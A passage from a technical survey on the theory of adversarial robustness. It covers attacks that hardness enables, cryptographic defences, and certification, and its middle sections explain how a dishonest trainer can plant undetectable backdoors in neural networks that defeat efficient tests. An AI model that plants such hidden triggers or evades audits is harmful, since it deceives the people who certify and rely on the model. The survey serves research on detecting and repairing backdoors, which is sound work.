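1. An input with label 0 is a 0 followed by an output of the generator. An input with label 1 is a 1 followed by a random string.
2. An ordinary learner reads the first coordinate and makes no errors.
3. The attacker sets the first coordinate to 0.
4. The defender now has to tell the generator's outputs from random strings. Labelled samples don't help, because anyone who knows $N$ can make them by squaring. So no efficient learner does noticeably better than chance.

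A robust classifier does exist, because the generator has few possible outputs. If the outputs are twice as long as the seed, a typical random string differs from even the nearest one in about 11% of its bits. A classifier with unlimited time could therefore search for the nearest output and still be right after 5% of the bits are changed.

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues also state that the factors of $N$ make such a classifier efficient. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, point out that this is known only when a constant number of bits are wrong. The backward check needs an intact string, so the classifier has to try every possible correction. For a string of 2,000 bits, there are about 1.3 billion ways to choose 3 wrong bits and about $3 \times 10^{26}$ ways to choose 10. It is an old open question in computational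 number theory whether the factors help at all when the last value $x_m$ is missing.

### Repairing the task with a code

Degwekar and colleagues avoid this problem with an error-correcting code, which lets a decoder undo the attacker's changes. They also use a pseudorandom function $F_k$, which assigns a bit to every string $x$ in a way that looks random to anyone without the key $k$. An input with label $b$ is

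$$\big(b,\ \mathsf{Encode}(x,\ F_k(x) \oplus b)\big),$$

where $x$ is a random string. As before, the first bit reveals the label. A classifier that knows $k$ can ignore the first bit, decode the rest, and compare the last bit of the message with $F_k(x)$. It is efficient and always right, even if the attacker changes one eighth of the bits.

The attacker needs to change only the first bit, setting it to 0. A learner without $k$ must then predict $F_k$ at a string it has never seen, and no efficient learner can do this better than chance. The construction works if one-way functions exist, which is the weakest assumption commonly used in cryptography.

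If the attacker overwrites the first bit with a random bit instead, no efficient defender can detect the change either. To a defender without $k$, the first bit and the hidden bit look like two independent coin tosses with or without the change. So this task also has a transferable attack, which needs a weaker assumption than the public-key encryption that Gluch and colleagues used for theirs.

In this task, an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn. Degwekar and colleagues replace $F_k$ with a fixed function $g$ that no efficient algorithm can predict better than chance, which gives a task with no efficient robust classifier. A counting argument shows that such functions exist, so the result needs no unproven assumption.

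In another task, the size of the perturbation determines whether an efficient robust classifier exists. The inputs are codewords of a random linear code, labelled 0, and the same codewords with every bit flipped, labelled 1. Linear algebra separates the two classes easily until the attacker flips some bits at random. If codewords have 10,000 bits and the attacker flips 10 of them, the task's designer can build a secret into the code that makes robust classification efficient, but no efficient learner can find that secret. If the attacker flips 1,000 bits, no efficient robust classifier exists, although an inefficient one still does. Both results assume that decoding noisy codewords is hard, but they use different versions of that assumption.

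### The win-win argument

These tasks all have hard problems built into them. Degwekar and colleagues prove a converse, that if a robust classifier exists but is hard to learn, one can build cryptography from the task. Suppose a robust classifier $R$ is right with probability at least 0.9 after any allowed perturbation, but a single efficient attacker $P$ makes inputs on which every efficient learner is right with probability at most 0.6.

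1. Let $D_0'$ and $D_1'$ be the distributions that $P$ produces from inputs with label 0 and label 1.
2. $R$ outputs 1 with probability at least 0.9 on $D_1'$ and at most 0.1 on $D_0'$, so the two distributions are at a distance of at least 0.8.
3. An efficient test whose rates of answering 1 differed by more than 0.2 would be right more than 60% of the time, which contradicts the assumption about learners.
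4. The two distributions are therefore far apart but hard to tell apart, like the EFID pairs that transferable attacks give, and such a pair yields a one-way function.

So either an efficient learner can find a robust classifier, or the task yields a cryptographic tool. In some cases the tool is close to public-key encryption. If a learner can produce fresh inputs of each class, anyone can encrypt a bit $b$ by sampling an input with label $b$ and perturbing it with $P$, and the robust classifier $R$ is the decryption key. But this also requires generating the task together with $R$, which is impossible when the task comes from nature.

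Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if classifying images gave rise to cryptography. They therefore suggest the optimistic reading that efficient robust learners exist for natural tasks but researchers haven't found them yet.

The theorem supports this reading only if two conditions hold. First, an efficient algorithm must be able to sample the task. The formal statement omits this condition, but without it the task built from $g$ would prove, by little more than a counting argument, that one-way functions exist and hence that P ≠ NP. Second, a single attacker must fool every efficient learner. If we know only that each learner has some attacker that fools it, a min-max argument like the one behind the three-way theorem gives a single attacker that fools all learners up to a given running time. But that attacker may need more time than the learners, so it isn't enough to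 build a one-way function.

Results on Gaussian data offer some further support. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) connects robustness to Gaussian surface area, which measures how much of the data lies close to the boundary between the labels. Robust functions have a small surface area because few inputs lie near their boundaries, and functions with a small surface area can be learned efficiently from Gaussian data. However, the learned hypothesis may be accurate without being robust. The paper leaves open whether some classes of robust functions can be learned efficiently only through non-robust hypotheses.

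### Signatures that stop efficient attackers

Hardness can also protect the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) starts from any task with a classifier $h$ whose error is low ($\alpha$) on natural inputs but much higher ($\beta$) when an attacker may change $b$ bits. It then adds a digital signature to each input. Messages are signed with a secret key and signatures are checked with a public key, and no efficient attacker can sign a new message without the secret key.

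1. To make a natural input, draw $x$ from the original task and generate a fresh pair of keys.
2. Sign $x$ to get a short signature $\sigma$, and protect the public key $\mathsf{vk}$ with an error-correcting code.
3. The new input is $(x, \sigma, \mathsf{Encode}(\mathsf{vk}))$, and its label is the label of $x$.
4. The new classifier decodes $\mathsf{vk}$ and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier returns $h(x)$. Otherwise it rejects the input.

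An attacker that changes only $\sigma$ gains nothing, because the classifier then either rejects or returns $h(x)$ as before. If the attacker changes $x$, it needs a valid signature on the new $x$, which it can't compute. It could sign with its own key, but to replace the public key it would have to change a constant fraction of the encoded key's bits, more than the code can correct. Efficient attackers therefore cause an error of at most $\alpha$ plus a negligible amount.

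An attacker with unlimited time can find a harmful change to $x$ and then try every possible signature. If 10 changed bits are enough to fool $h$ and signatures have 256 bits, the attacker needs to change at most 266 bits and succeeds with probability at least $\beta$.

A second construction works for classifiers that must answer every time. Inputs with label 1 contain $n$ copies of a valid signature, and the classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. An efficient attacker almost never succeeds, because it can't forge a signature and the perturbation limit keeps it from spoiling all $n$ copies. A computationally unlimited attacker can write one valid signature into any input with label 0, which makes the classifier wrong on half of all inputs.

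Garg and colleagues also apply their signatures to tasks like those of Bubeck and Degwekar, where no efficient learner finds a robust classifier. Overwriting the first bit then invalidates the signature, and because signatures are hard to forge, this stops the attack that the hardness of learning made possible. They state that attackers with unlimited computing power still cause an error close to 1 in every efficiently learned classifier. But the tasks they cite have two equally likely labels, so, as in the public-key task, no attack can guarantee an error above about 1/2.

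These constructions prove that efficient and unlimited attackers can differ greatly in power, but they are a poor model for a practical defence. A designer who may attach data to every input could attach an error-corrected copy of $x$, which would protect the label even from unlimited attackers. If the attacker may send any input, it can generate its own keys and sign that input, so the protection disappears.

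A converse also holds, as with robust learning. One can easily check an adversarial example by counting the changed bits and running the classifier. If unlimited attackers succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones, finding adversarial examples is a puzzle that often has a solution no efficient algorithm can find. Garg and colleagues amplify this gap by combining many puzzles, and conclude that some problems in NP are hard on average. They leave open whether the gap also implies one-way functions, which would require generating the puzzles together with their solutions.

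### Keeping part of the classifier secret

A defender can also hide a secret inside the classifier. Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, consider a server that returns only labels. For a task with $N$ classes, the defender trains $M$ binary classifiers, tossing a coin for each class in each classifier to label it $+1$ or $-1$. This gives every class a secret codeword of $M$ signs. To classify an input, the server finds the codeword nearest to the $M$ classifiers' answers, and abstains if more than a small share $r$ of the signs disagree with it.

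Two codewords differ in about half of their signs, so a successful attack has to change the answers of nearly half the classifiers at once, without knowing which half. Suppose any perturbation fails to fool a random binary classifier with probability at least $\delta$, where $\delta > 2r$. The chance of fooling the whole system is then below

$$\exp\!\big(-2M(\delta/2 - r)^2\big).$$

With $M = 1{,}000$, $\delta = 0.2$ and $r = 0.05$, this is about 0.7%.

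The assumption about $\delta$ is empirical, and Shi and colleagues tested it with two existing attacks on small colour images. It doesn't limit the attacker's computing power, so the protection comes from the secret codewords, not from a computationally hard problem. The proof allows many queries, but the attacker must choose them all before seeing any answers. The theorem therefore doesn't cover attacks that adapt each query to the previous answers, which often use 10,000 or more queries.

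### Where efficient attackers do as well as unlimited ones

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, identify a broad class of tasks in which hardness can't protect the defender. Their condition is that the inputs follow a product distribution, meaning that each of the $n$ coordinates is drawn independently of the others. Suppose a classifier has error $\mu$ on such inputs. An attacker that runs in polynomial time can raise the error to $\rho$ by changing, on average, at most

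$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n \ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

coordinates. For a million coordinates and an initial error of 10%, about 46,000 changes (4.6% of the input) raise the error to 99%.

Mathematicians already knew from concentration of measure that small perturbations can cause errors. Suppose a classifier takes 10,000 fair coin tosses as input and errs only when at least 5,100 are heads. That happens about 2.3% of the time, yet a typical sequence has about 5,000 heads, so changing about 100 tosses is enough to cause an error.

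Mahloujifar and Mahmoody show how to find such routes efficiently. The attacker goes through the coordinates in order and keeps track of the probability that the classifier will err if all later coordinates are random. It estimates this probability by sampling. For a threshold $\tau$ of about $\mu/\sqrt n$, it acts as follows:

1. If some value of the next coordinate would raise the probability by at least $\tau$, choose that value.
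2. Otherwise, if the actual value would lower the probability by at least $\tau$, replace it with a value that does not lower it.
3. Otherwise, leave the coordinate alone.

Each change raises the probability by at least $\tau$ on average, and the probability can't exceed 1, so the attacker makes at most about $1/\tau$ changes. The unchanged coordinates each move the probability by less than $\tau$ and don't lower it on average. Azuma's inequality bounds how far such small random steps drift, so they rarely add up to a fall of $\mu$. Once every coordinate is fixed, the probability is either 0 or 1. Reaching 0 would require a fall of $\mu$ from the starting value, so the probability almost always ends at 1.

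The bound on the number of changes is weak for small inputs. With 784 coordinates, as in a small image of a digit, it allows the attacker to change every coordinate unless the initial error is above 16%. The running time is polynomial, but the proven bound on it grows like $n^{12}$. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) later extended the attack to much smaller initial errors, as low as one over any polynomial in $n$.

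### What decides which side hardness helps

The attack on independent coordinates can't break the signatures of Garg and colleagues, because their coordinates depend on one another. When coordinates are independent, the attacker can change $x$ and leave the rest as they are. Here, the attacker would also have to fill in the remaining coordinates as they would naturally appear next to the new $x$, which requires forging a signature.

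In the task built from $F_k$, the dependence hurts the defender. The attacker destroys an easy clue by overwriting one bit, and the defender must then work out the label from a relation between $x$ and the hidden bit that the defender can't compute. So hardness helps the attacker when recovering the label requires a secret, and helps the defender when making a consistent change requires one. If neither requires a secret, as with independent coordinates, hardness may not help the defender at all.

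Images don't fit either protective case well. Their pixels depend on one another, but an attacker can alter them without a secret key, and the method of Goodfellow and colleagues finds adversarial perturbations with a single gradient calculation. Garg and colleagues leave open whether any natural task, such as image classification, can have a classifier that only attackers with unlimited computing power can fool.

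## Can an efficient test certify that a trained classifier is robust?

A defender that trains its own model can use the training samples to flag doubtful inputs. Many organisations instead buy a model or pay a company to train one. The buyer can estimate the model's accuracy by testing it on fresh labelled samples. It's much harder to check that no small change to an input makes the model err, and this may be impossible if the seller is dishonest.

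### Models that pass every efficient test

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a client who expects a classifier $h$ from an agreed training algorithm. A dishonest trainer delivers a different classifier $\tilde h$ and keeps a secret key. The classifier has an undetectable backdoor if two conditions hold:

- With the key, the trainer can efficiently turn any input $x$ into a nearby $x'$ that gets a different label.
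- Without the key, no efficient test can tell $\tilde h$ from $h$ with more than a negligible advantage.

If the agreed algorithm produces robust classifiers, then $\tilde h$ passes for one of them, although every input has an adversarial example nearby. A short reduction shows why this defeats certification:

1. Suppose an efficient certifier accepts the robust $h$ with probability at least $1-a$ and the backdoored $\tilde h$ with probability at most $b$.
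2. Used as a distinguisher, it accepts the two at rates that differ by at least $1-a-b$.
3. Undetectability makes this difference negligible, so $a+b$ is at least 1 minus a negligible amount.

A certifier that accepts 95% of the robust classifiers therefore also accepts about 95% of the backdoored ones. If it accepts no backdoored classifiers, it must reject nearly all the robust ones that the algorithm produces.

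Adversarial examples can be near every input and still be too rare for a search to find. A string of 10,000 bits has about $3 \times 10^{135}$ neighbours that differ from it in at most 50 bits. If a classifier mislabels a fraction $2^{-100}$ of all strings, scattered at random, a typical string still has about $10^{105}$ mislabelled neighbours, but a billion queries would find a mislabelled string with probability below $10^{-21}$.

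### Querying the model and reading its weights

The strength of the result depends on what the test can access. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, every training algorithm can have a backdoor that is undetectable to efficient tests that can only query the classifier. No efficient algorithm that can query both $h$ and $\tilde h$ can find even one input on which they differ.

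Tests that examine the weights are harder to fool, and the proofs that they can be fooled cover only two kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. For networks that apply cosines to random weighted sums of the input, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. For networks of ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero, it assumes that no efficient algorithm can find certain sparse patterns in random data. In both cases, the trainer can follow the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, so a proof of correct training would also have to cover the random numbers used.

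When a test can only query the classifier, the obstacle applies to any conceivable robust learning algorithm, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues write. Their claim is too broad for tests that read the weights, because some algorithms are then exempt. For example, a linear classifier labels $x$ by the sign of $w \cdot x + b$, and the distance from $x$ to the nearest point with the other label is $|w \cdot x + b| / \lVert w \rVert$. Anyone who has the weights can compute this distance, so a linear classifier can't have hidden adversarial examples.

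*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, even without the key, one can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in the backdoored cosine networks than the key provides. Such an attack must succeed about as often on honest networks, because otherwise running it would tell the two apart. The honest networks therefore aren't robust to those perturbations either, so the backdoored networks convincingly imitate an ordinary classifier but not a robust one.

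### Backdoors that unlimited computing power can't detect

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a bound on the total variation distance between the full descriptions of honest and backdoored deep networks, including all the weights. If the first layer compresses $n$ input values to $m$, the distance is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. This limits the advantage of any test, whatever its computing power. With $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $m = 100$, for example, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.01. The bound isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, and an efficient test can achieve an advantage of roughly that order.

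The backdoor gives access to "invariance-based" adversarial examples, which are the reverse of the usual kind. Instead of a small change to the input that greatly changes the output, the trainer finds a large change that leaves the output almost the same. Formally, two different inputs $x$ and $x'$ are $\delta$-colliding for a model $M$ if

$$\lVert M(x') - M(x) \rVert \le \delta.$$

A system that matches images by comparing their outputs would then treat two different images as the same. For every input, the trainer can find another input with nearly the same output. If standard lattice problems are hard, no outsider can efficiently find any pair whose outputs are nearly as close, and the trainer's advantage grows roughly like $2^{n/m}$.

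The theorem requires a first layer of random weights that training leaves fixed, inputs made of whole numbers from a limited range, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The last condition excludes most ordinary classifiers, since a network that ends in ten class scores usually has to compress its data. The theorem covers networks that produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent an image. It does not address whether a test can certify that small changes to an input leave its label unchanged.

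The experiments are small. Bogdanov and colleagues trained an embedding network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing, and a linear classifier on its embeddings was about 89% accurate. They used the backdoor to alter a picture of a boot, and the altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than a different boot's was. But the first layer took 784 values to 256, for which $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little secrecy at this size. They leave the actual distance to future work.

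They also tried to find collisions in single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. Even the best of three algorithms only found outputs hundreds of millions of times further apart than the planted ones. They acknowledge that the planted collisions are too close for the statistical guarantee to apply. Efficient tests may still fail to detect the backdoor.

### Certifying a new classifier

The reduction rules out certifying the classifier that the seller delivers. It doesn't stop the buyer from building a different classifier from it and certifying that one. In randomised smoothing, the buyer adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times and returns the label that $f$ gives most often:

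$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose there are two labels, and the winning label has probability $p$ at $x$. The probability falls fastest if the boundary of $f$ is a flat plane and $x$ moves straight towards it. After a move of length $r$, the probability is then $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It stays above one half as long as

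$$r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, no change shorter than 0.58 can alter the label that $g$ gives. The buyer estimates $p$ by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used this method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and certified correct answers on 49% of images against changes of length up to 0.5. Moving one colour value of one pixel by half its range makes a change of about that length.

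The guarantee holds for every $f$, whether honestly trained or backdoored, so smoothing does not require detecting a backdoor. The certificates can look the same in both cases without contradiction, because both smoothed classifiers are robust.

However, the certificate guarantees only that the label stays constant, and the label may be wrong. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that smoothing preserves accuracy, up to a loss that grows with $\sigma$, if the correct labels and the input distribution vary smoothly enough. A trainer who knows $\sigma$ can also plan for perturbations larger than the certificate covers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a seller can corrupt $f$ throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that smoothing robustly returns the wrong label there.

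### Repair without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this by querying the model far from the input in question. Their idea comes from program self-correction, a 1980s technique. Suppose a program should multiply its input by a constant $c$ modulo $N$ but is wrong on a small share of inputs. To compute $cx$, one can pick a random $u$, run the program on $u$ and $x-u$, and add the results modulo $N$. Each input is uniformly random on its own, so the program is probably right on both, even if someone sabotaged it on $x$.

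The same approach works for labels that are nearly linear. Let the inputs be uniform over a convex region inside the unit ball in $n$ dimensions. Suppose that, except on at most 1% of inputs, the correct labels are within $\delta/20n$ of a linear function $h$ (plus a constant), and the suspect model $f$ is equally close to the labels. An attacker who knows where $f$ is corrupt chooses an input $x^*$. The defender estimates $h(x^*)$ as follows:

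1. Draw a random point $x$ from the region, at distance $r$ from $x^*$. Let $t$ be the distance from $x^*$ to the edge of the region in that direction.
2. Pick a second point $x'$ on the same ray. Draw its distance $r'$ from $x^*$ with density $n r'^{\,n-1}/t^n$.
3. Query $f$ at both points and extend the line through the answers back to $x^*$:

$$\hat y = \frac{r f(x') - r' f(x)}{r - r'}.$$

4. Discard the estimate if $r/|r-r'|$ exceeds $4n$. Repeat, and take the median of the rest.

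The density in step 2 makes $x'$ uniform over the region, as $x$ is, so $f$ is probably accurate at both points, whatever its output at $x^*$. A uniform choice along the ray would put too many points near $x^*$, because most of the volume in high dimensions is far from any given point.

For example, suppose $h$ equals $3 + 2r$ along the ray, and the two distances are 0.98 and 0.95. With the correct answers, 4.96 and 4.90, the formula gives exactly 3. If $f(x)$ is too high by 0.001, the formula gives 2.968, an error about 32 times as large. The error grows because the two points are close together and $x^*$ is far from both.

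In general, $f$ is within $\delta/10n$ of $h$ at a good point. The cut-off in step 4 ensures that the absolute values of the two weights in the formula sum to at most $8n+1 \le 9n$, so a pair of good points gives an error of at most $9n \cdot \delta/10n = 0.9\,\delta$. At least one pair in eight passes the cut-off, and at most 32% of the pairs that pass include a bad point. The median is therefore within $\delta$ of $h(x^*)$, except with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of repetitions.

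The number of queries doesn't depend on $n$, and the defender needs no labelled samples, whereas learning a linear function takes on the order of $n$ labelled samples. But the suspect model must be very accurate, to within 0.000005 on 99% of inputs when there are 1,000 dimensions and the target error is 0.1. For polynomials of degree $d$, a similar method increases the error by a factor of order $(nd^2)^d$.

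The defender can check the model's accuracy on a few samples, but has to assume that the correct labels are nearly linear and that the inputs are uniform. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use a 2009 result by Feldman to show that a repair method that works for every distribution can't be much more efficient than training a new model, because someone without the suspect model could draw a sample, treat it as the whole distribution, and use it to answer all the method's queries.

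### Flagging the input instead of the model

A buyer who can't detect a backdoor in the model may still notice when an input triggers it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a class of functions $\mathcal F$ as $\varepsilon$-defendable if a defender can win this game with high probability:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution $\mathcal D$ and a function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
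2. A trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker chooses $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$, which must differ from $f$ at $x^*$ but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of natural inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and must say which. It can read the function's full description.

The trigger must be random because an attacker that knew $x^*$ from the start could choose an $f$ with an exceptional label at $x^*$ and a normal $f^*$. The defender would then see nothing unusual in $f^*$. But the random trigger also means that the game doesn't cover an attacker who constructs an adversarial input after seeing the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead let the attacker pick the input but not the task.

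Without limits on computation, the defender's best winning probability is $1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal F$, or one half if that is larger. The defender predicts the input's label from about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs labelled by the suspect function, without using the label that function gives to the input itself. A sample of this size has at least a 4/5 chance of containing no input where $f^*$ differs from $f$. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the vote differs from the suspect function's label. For $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the defender fails at most about 0.015% of the time.

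Replacing the predictor with an efficient learner gives an efficient defence, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. The converse is false, at least when all parties can query a shared random function. Defence can be much faster than learning, for example for decision trees with few leaves on uniformly random bit strings. If $x^*$ reaches a leaf at depth $k$ in $f$ and at depth $k'$ in $f^*$, then the two trees disagree on at least a share $2^{-(k+k')}$ of inputs. So if $\varepsilon$ is small, at least one of the two leaves must be deep, and a random input rarely reaches a deep leaf in $f$. The defender evaluates the tree it received and raises the alarm if the leaf is deep.

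Christiano and colleagues prove that, for general polynomial-size circuits, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a way of rewriting programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. In their construction, a defender who knew the secret used to build $f$ could easily recognise the trigger. They therefore suggest studying defenders who also have information about how the model was made, such as its training data.

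## Can a defender do better by computing after the input arrives?

Randomised smoothing and the self-correction method both do extra computation on each input before answering. Gluch and colleagues prove that in two specially built tasks, where each input has many correct answers, such computation can achieve something that a model fixed in advance cannot. They also show that in classification, where each input has one correct answer, a fixed defence can always match one that does the extra computation.

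### Active defences

An active defence has two phases. In the training phase, the defender draws samples, publishes a model $f$ and a flagging rule, and may keep some data private. The attacker studies what the defender published and sends an input $x$. In the inference phase, the defender computes an answer to $x$, and may use the private data and draw new samples to do so. It then applies the published rule to decide whether to flag $x$.

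Both $f$ and the inference phase must be accurate on natural inputs. Against every attacker within the size bound, either the inference phase must answer most of the attacker's inputs correctly, or the rule must flag them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.

| | What the attacker sees before choosing inputs | How the defender answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed defence | Model and flagging rule | With the published model |
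| Active defence | Model and flagging rule | With a new computation on the input |
| Defender facing a transferable attack | Nothing | With a new computation on the input |

An active defence therefore gives the attacker as much information as a fixed defence does, but publishing that information does not limit what the defender can compute. A fixed defence is the special case in which the inference phase only evaluates $f$.

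### Tasks with many valid answers

Gluch and colleagues call a task generative if an input can have several valid answers. Proving a theorem is an example, since most theorems have many proofs. The function $h$ now takes an input and an answer, and returns 0 if the answer is valid and 1 if it isn't.

The defence that the equilibrium argument gives for classification compares two sets of answers to the same inputs and raises the flag if they differ too much. This works because each input has only one correct label, so when two answers differ, at least one must be wrong. In a generative task such as writing proofs, two different answers can both be right, so a difference doesn't show that either is wrong. The defender wouldn't need the comparison if it could check answers directly, but it has only seen samples of valid answers and may have no way to check a new one.

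### A task that certifies work

The first task uses a machine that works through a long puzzle step by step.

1. An input of level $\ell$ contains the machine's state after $\ell$ steps, the number $\ell$ and a short proof that the state is correct.
2. A valid answer contains the state after at least $\ell + \sqrt{\ell}$ steps, again with a proof. At level 100, for example, the answer must reach level 110 or higher.
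3. A natural input has level $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so half of all natural inputs have level 1, and a level above 50 practically never occurs.
4. Half of the natural inputs are encrypted, and their answers must be encrypted too.

An input with an invalid proof counts as correctly answered whatever the defender does, so the attacker gains nothing by sending gibberish.

The construction needs three cryptographic tools:

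- A non-parallelising language supplies puzzles that take many steps in sequence and that no circuit can solve much faster by working on many steps at once.
- Incrementally verifiable computation attaches a short proof to each state, which anyone can check and extend by one step.
- Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption is a version of fully homomorphic encryption in which any string, called an identity, can serve as a public key. The holder of a master key can issue the matching secret keys.

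### Why every cheap published model fails

Suppose a defender of size $S = 10^{12}$ uses all its computation to run the machine. (This example ignores the computation needed for the proofs and the encryption.) Training reaches level $10^{12}$. The model stores 100,000 of the states, at levels $10^7$, $2 \times 10^7$, ..., $10^{12}$, and answers each input with the lowest stored state that is valid. On natural inputs, the model is practically never wrong.

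The attacker starts with an input of level 1 and gets back the state at level $10^7$. Since every answer has the form of an input, the attacker can submit this state next and get back the state at level $2 \times 10^7$. After 100,000 questions, the attacker has the state at level $10^{12}$ without having run any of the trillion steps itself, and the model has no valid answer for this state.

A different model might store other states or run the machine a little itself, but it must eventually give an invalid answer. Each valid answer raises the square root of the level by almost $\tfrac12$, so about four million valid answers in a row would take the attacker to level $4 \times 10^{12}$. If the model needs 200,000 gates per answer, the attacker uses $8 \times 10^{11}$ gates. Training and attack together would then have reached that level with fewer than $2 \times 10^{12}$ gates, which contradicts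 the hardness of the puzzle.

The attacker encrypts the question that defeated the model, because the defender could otherwise see its level and flag it. Half the time, the attacker sends an ordinary unencrypted input instead, so that the mix of encrypted and unencrypted inputs matches that of natural inputs.

The defender could still try to publish a model that handles encrypted inputs better than clear ones. To counter this, the attacker must test the model on encrypted questions and decrypt its answers, which requires secret keys. Each encrypted sample therefore comes with a secret key for some unrelated identity. The attacker collects these keys, tries each question under several of them, and stops at the first question the model gets wrong every time. The model then almost certainly fails on at least half of all fresh encryptions of that question. Since the attacker sends such an encryption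 half the time, the model's error is at least about 1/4. No efficient flagging rule detects the attack.

### A million more steps

An active defence can start from the state the attacker sends. At level $10^{12}$, the defender needs only $\sqrt{10^{12}} = 10^6$ further steps to produce a valid answer, a millionth of the work done in training. An attacker with $10^{12}$ gates could advance the last stored state to at most about level $2 \times 10^{12}$, and the defender would then need about 1.4 million steps. If the input is encrypted, the defender runs the same steps under the encryption. Because it can't see the level, it always allows for the highest one the attacker could have reached.

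This inference phase flags nothing and has negligible error against every attacker whose size is at most a constant times $S$. It needs a proof system that can extend proofs made by someone else, which some systems can't do, and an encryption scheme whose overhead per gate doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

The example assumes that nobody can speed up solving the puzzle. The theorem allows some speed-up, assuming only that no circuit smaller than about $\tau^\eta$ can solve a puzzle of $\tau$ steps, where $\eta$ is a constant between $\tfrac12$ and 1. The inference phase then takes about $S^{1/(2\eta)}$ steps, and the theorem covers published models that use at most about $S^{1-1/(2\eta)}$ gates per answer. For $S = 10^{12}$ and $\eta = 0.9$, this gives 4.6 million steps and 215,000 gates, ignoring factors polynomial in $n$.

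The theorem depends on this limit on computation per answer. Without it, the defender could publish the inference procedure as its model, because the procedure uses no private data. The published model would be a fixed defence that answers every question an attacker of size about $S$ can produce. Gluch and colleagues include the limit in their formal statement, but their abstract describes the active defence as stronger than every defence that publishes a fixed model. For this task, they prove only that a defender who uses more computation per answer can withstand attacks that defeat every model that uses less.

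### The same separation for samples

In a second task, levels measure data instead of time. Each unencrypted sample contains a digital signature, and a level-$\ell$ input contains a proof that someone knows $\ell$ different signatures. A valid answer proves knowledge of at least $\ell + \sqrt{\ell}$. Two new tools replace the puzzle and its proofs:

- Strongly unforgeable signatures ensure that nobody without the signing key can make a new signature, even on a message that already has one.
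- A zero-knowledge succinct argument of knowledge is a short proof that someone knows certain data, and it reveals nothing else about the data.

Parties can therefore get signatures only from samples, and the attacker can't extract any from the model's proofs. Every model trained on $K$ samples fails against an attacker that draws on the order of $\sqrt K \log^2 n$ samples and queries the model as before. The active defence trains on $K$ samples, draws $4\sqrt K$ more when the input arrives, and has negligible error against polynomial-size attackers with up to $K/4$ samples.

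For example, if $K = 1{,}000{,}000$, the defender keeps 250,000 signatures from training. The attacker can't produce a valid question above level 250,000, and a question at that level needs an answer of at least level 250,500. The defender draws 4,000 new samples, takes 500 signatures from them and proves that it knows 250,500 signatures.

The separation doesn't depend on limiting computation, because the published model may use any polynomial amount per answer. It doesn't depend on new samples either. Training uses about 500,000 unencrypted samples but only half of their signatures, so the defender could set aside 500 of the unused signatures and draw no new samples later. A fixed defence can't keep such a reserve, because its answers come from the published model and the attacker can query that model until it fails.

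The reserve is enough because the game ends after one answer. If the game continued, the attacker could send the answer back as its next question, and the defender would need about 500 more signatures each time.

### Neither an attack nor a fixed defence

The running-time task also shows that a generative task can lack both a transferable attack and a fixed defence. The argument has two parts:

1. The inference phase uses neither the published model nor any private data, so it is a complete defender by itself, of size about $S^{1/(2\eta)}$. A transferable attacker sees no model and is therefore no better off than an attacker of the active defence who ignores $f$. Since no attacker of size proportional to $S$ fools the inference phase, none has a transferable attack against defenders of that size.
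2. Every fixed defence of size $S$ fails if its model is cheap enough to evaluate.

The first part considers attackers of size $S$ and defenders of size $S^{1/(2\eta)}$. Because $\eta$ is below 1, the defenders are somewhat larger than $\sqrt S$, so the gap is just below quadratic. The attack-or-defence theorem for classification needs a quadratic gap, so the two results cover different ranges. Gluch and colleagues leave open whether every learnable generative task has an attack or a defence at a quadratic gap, or at any larger polynomial gap.

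The second part again depends on the limit on how much a model may compute per answer. If published models could compute for as long as the inference phase does, the task would have a fixed defence.

### Why the argument fails for classification

In classification, anyone who has an active defence can turn it into a fixed one:

1. Publish the same model $f$, and toss a coin in training whose result stays private.
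2. If the coin shows heads, flag an input whenever the active defence would flag it.
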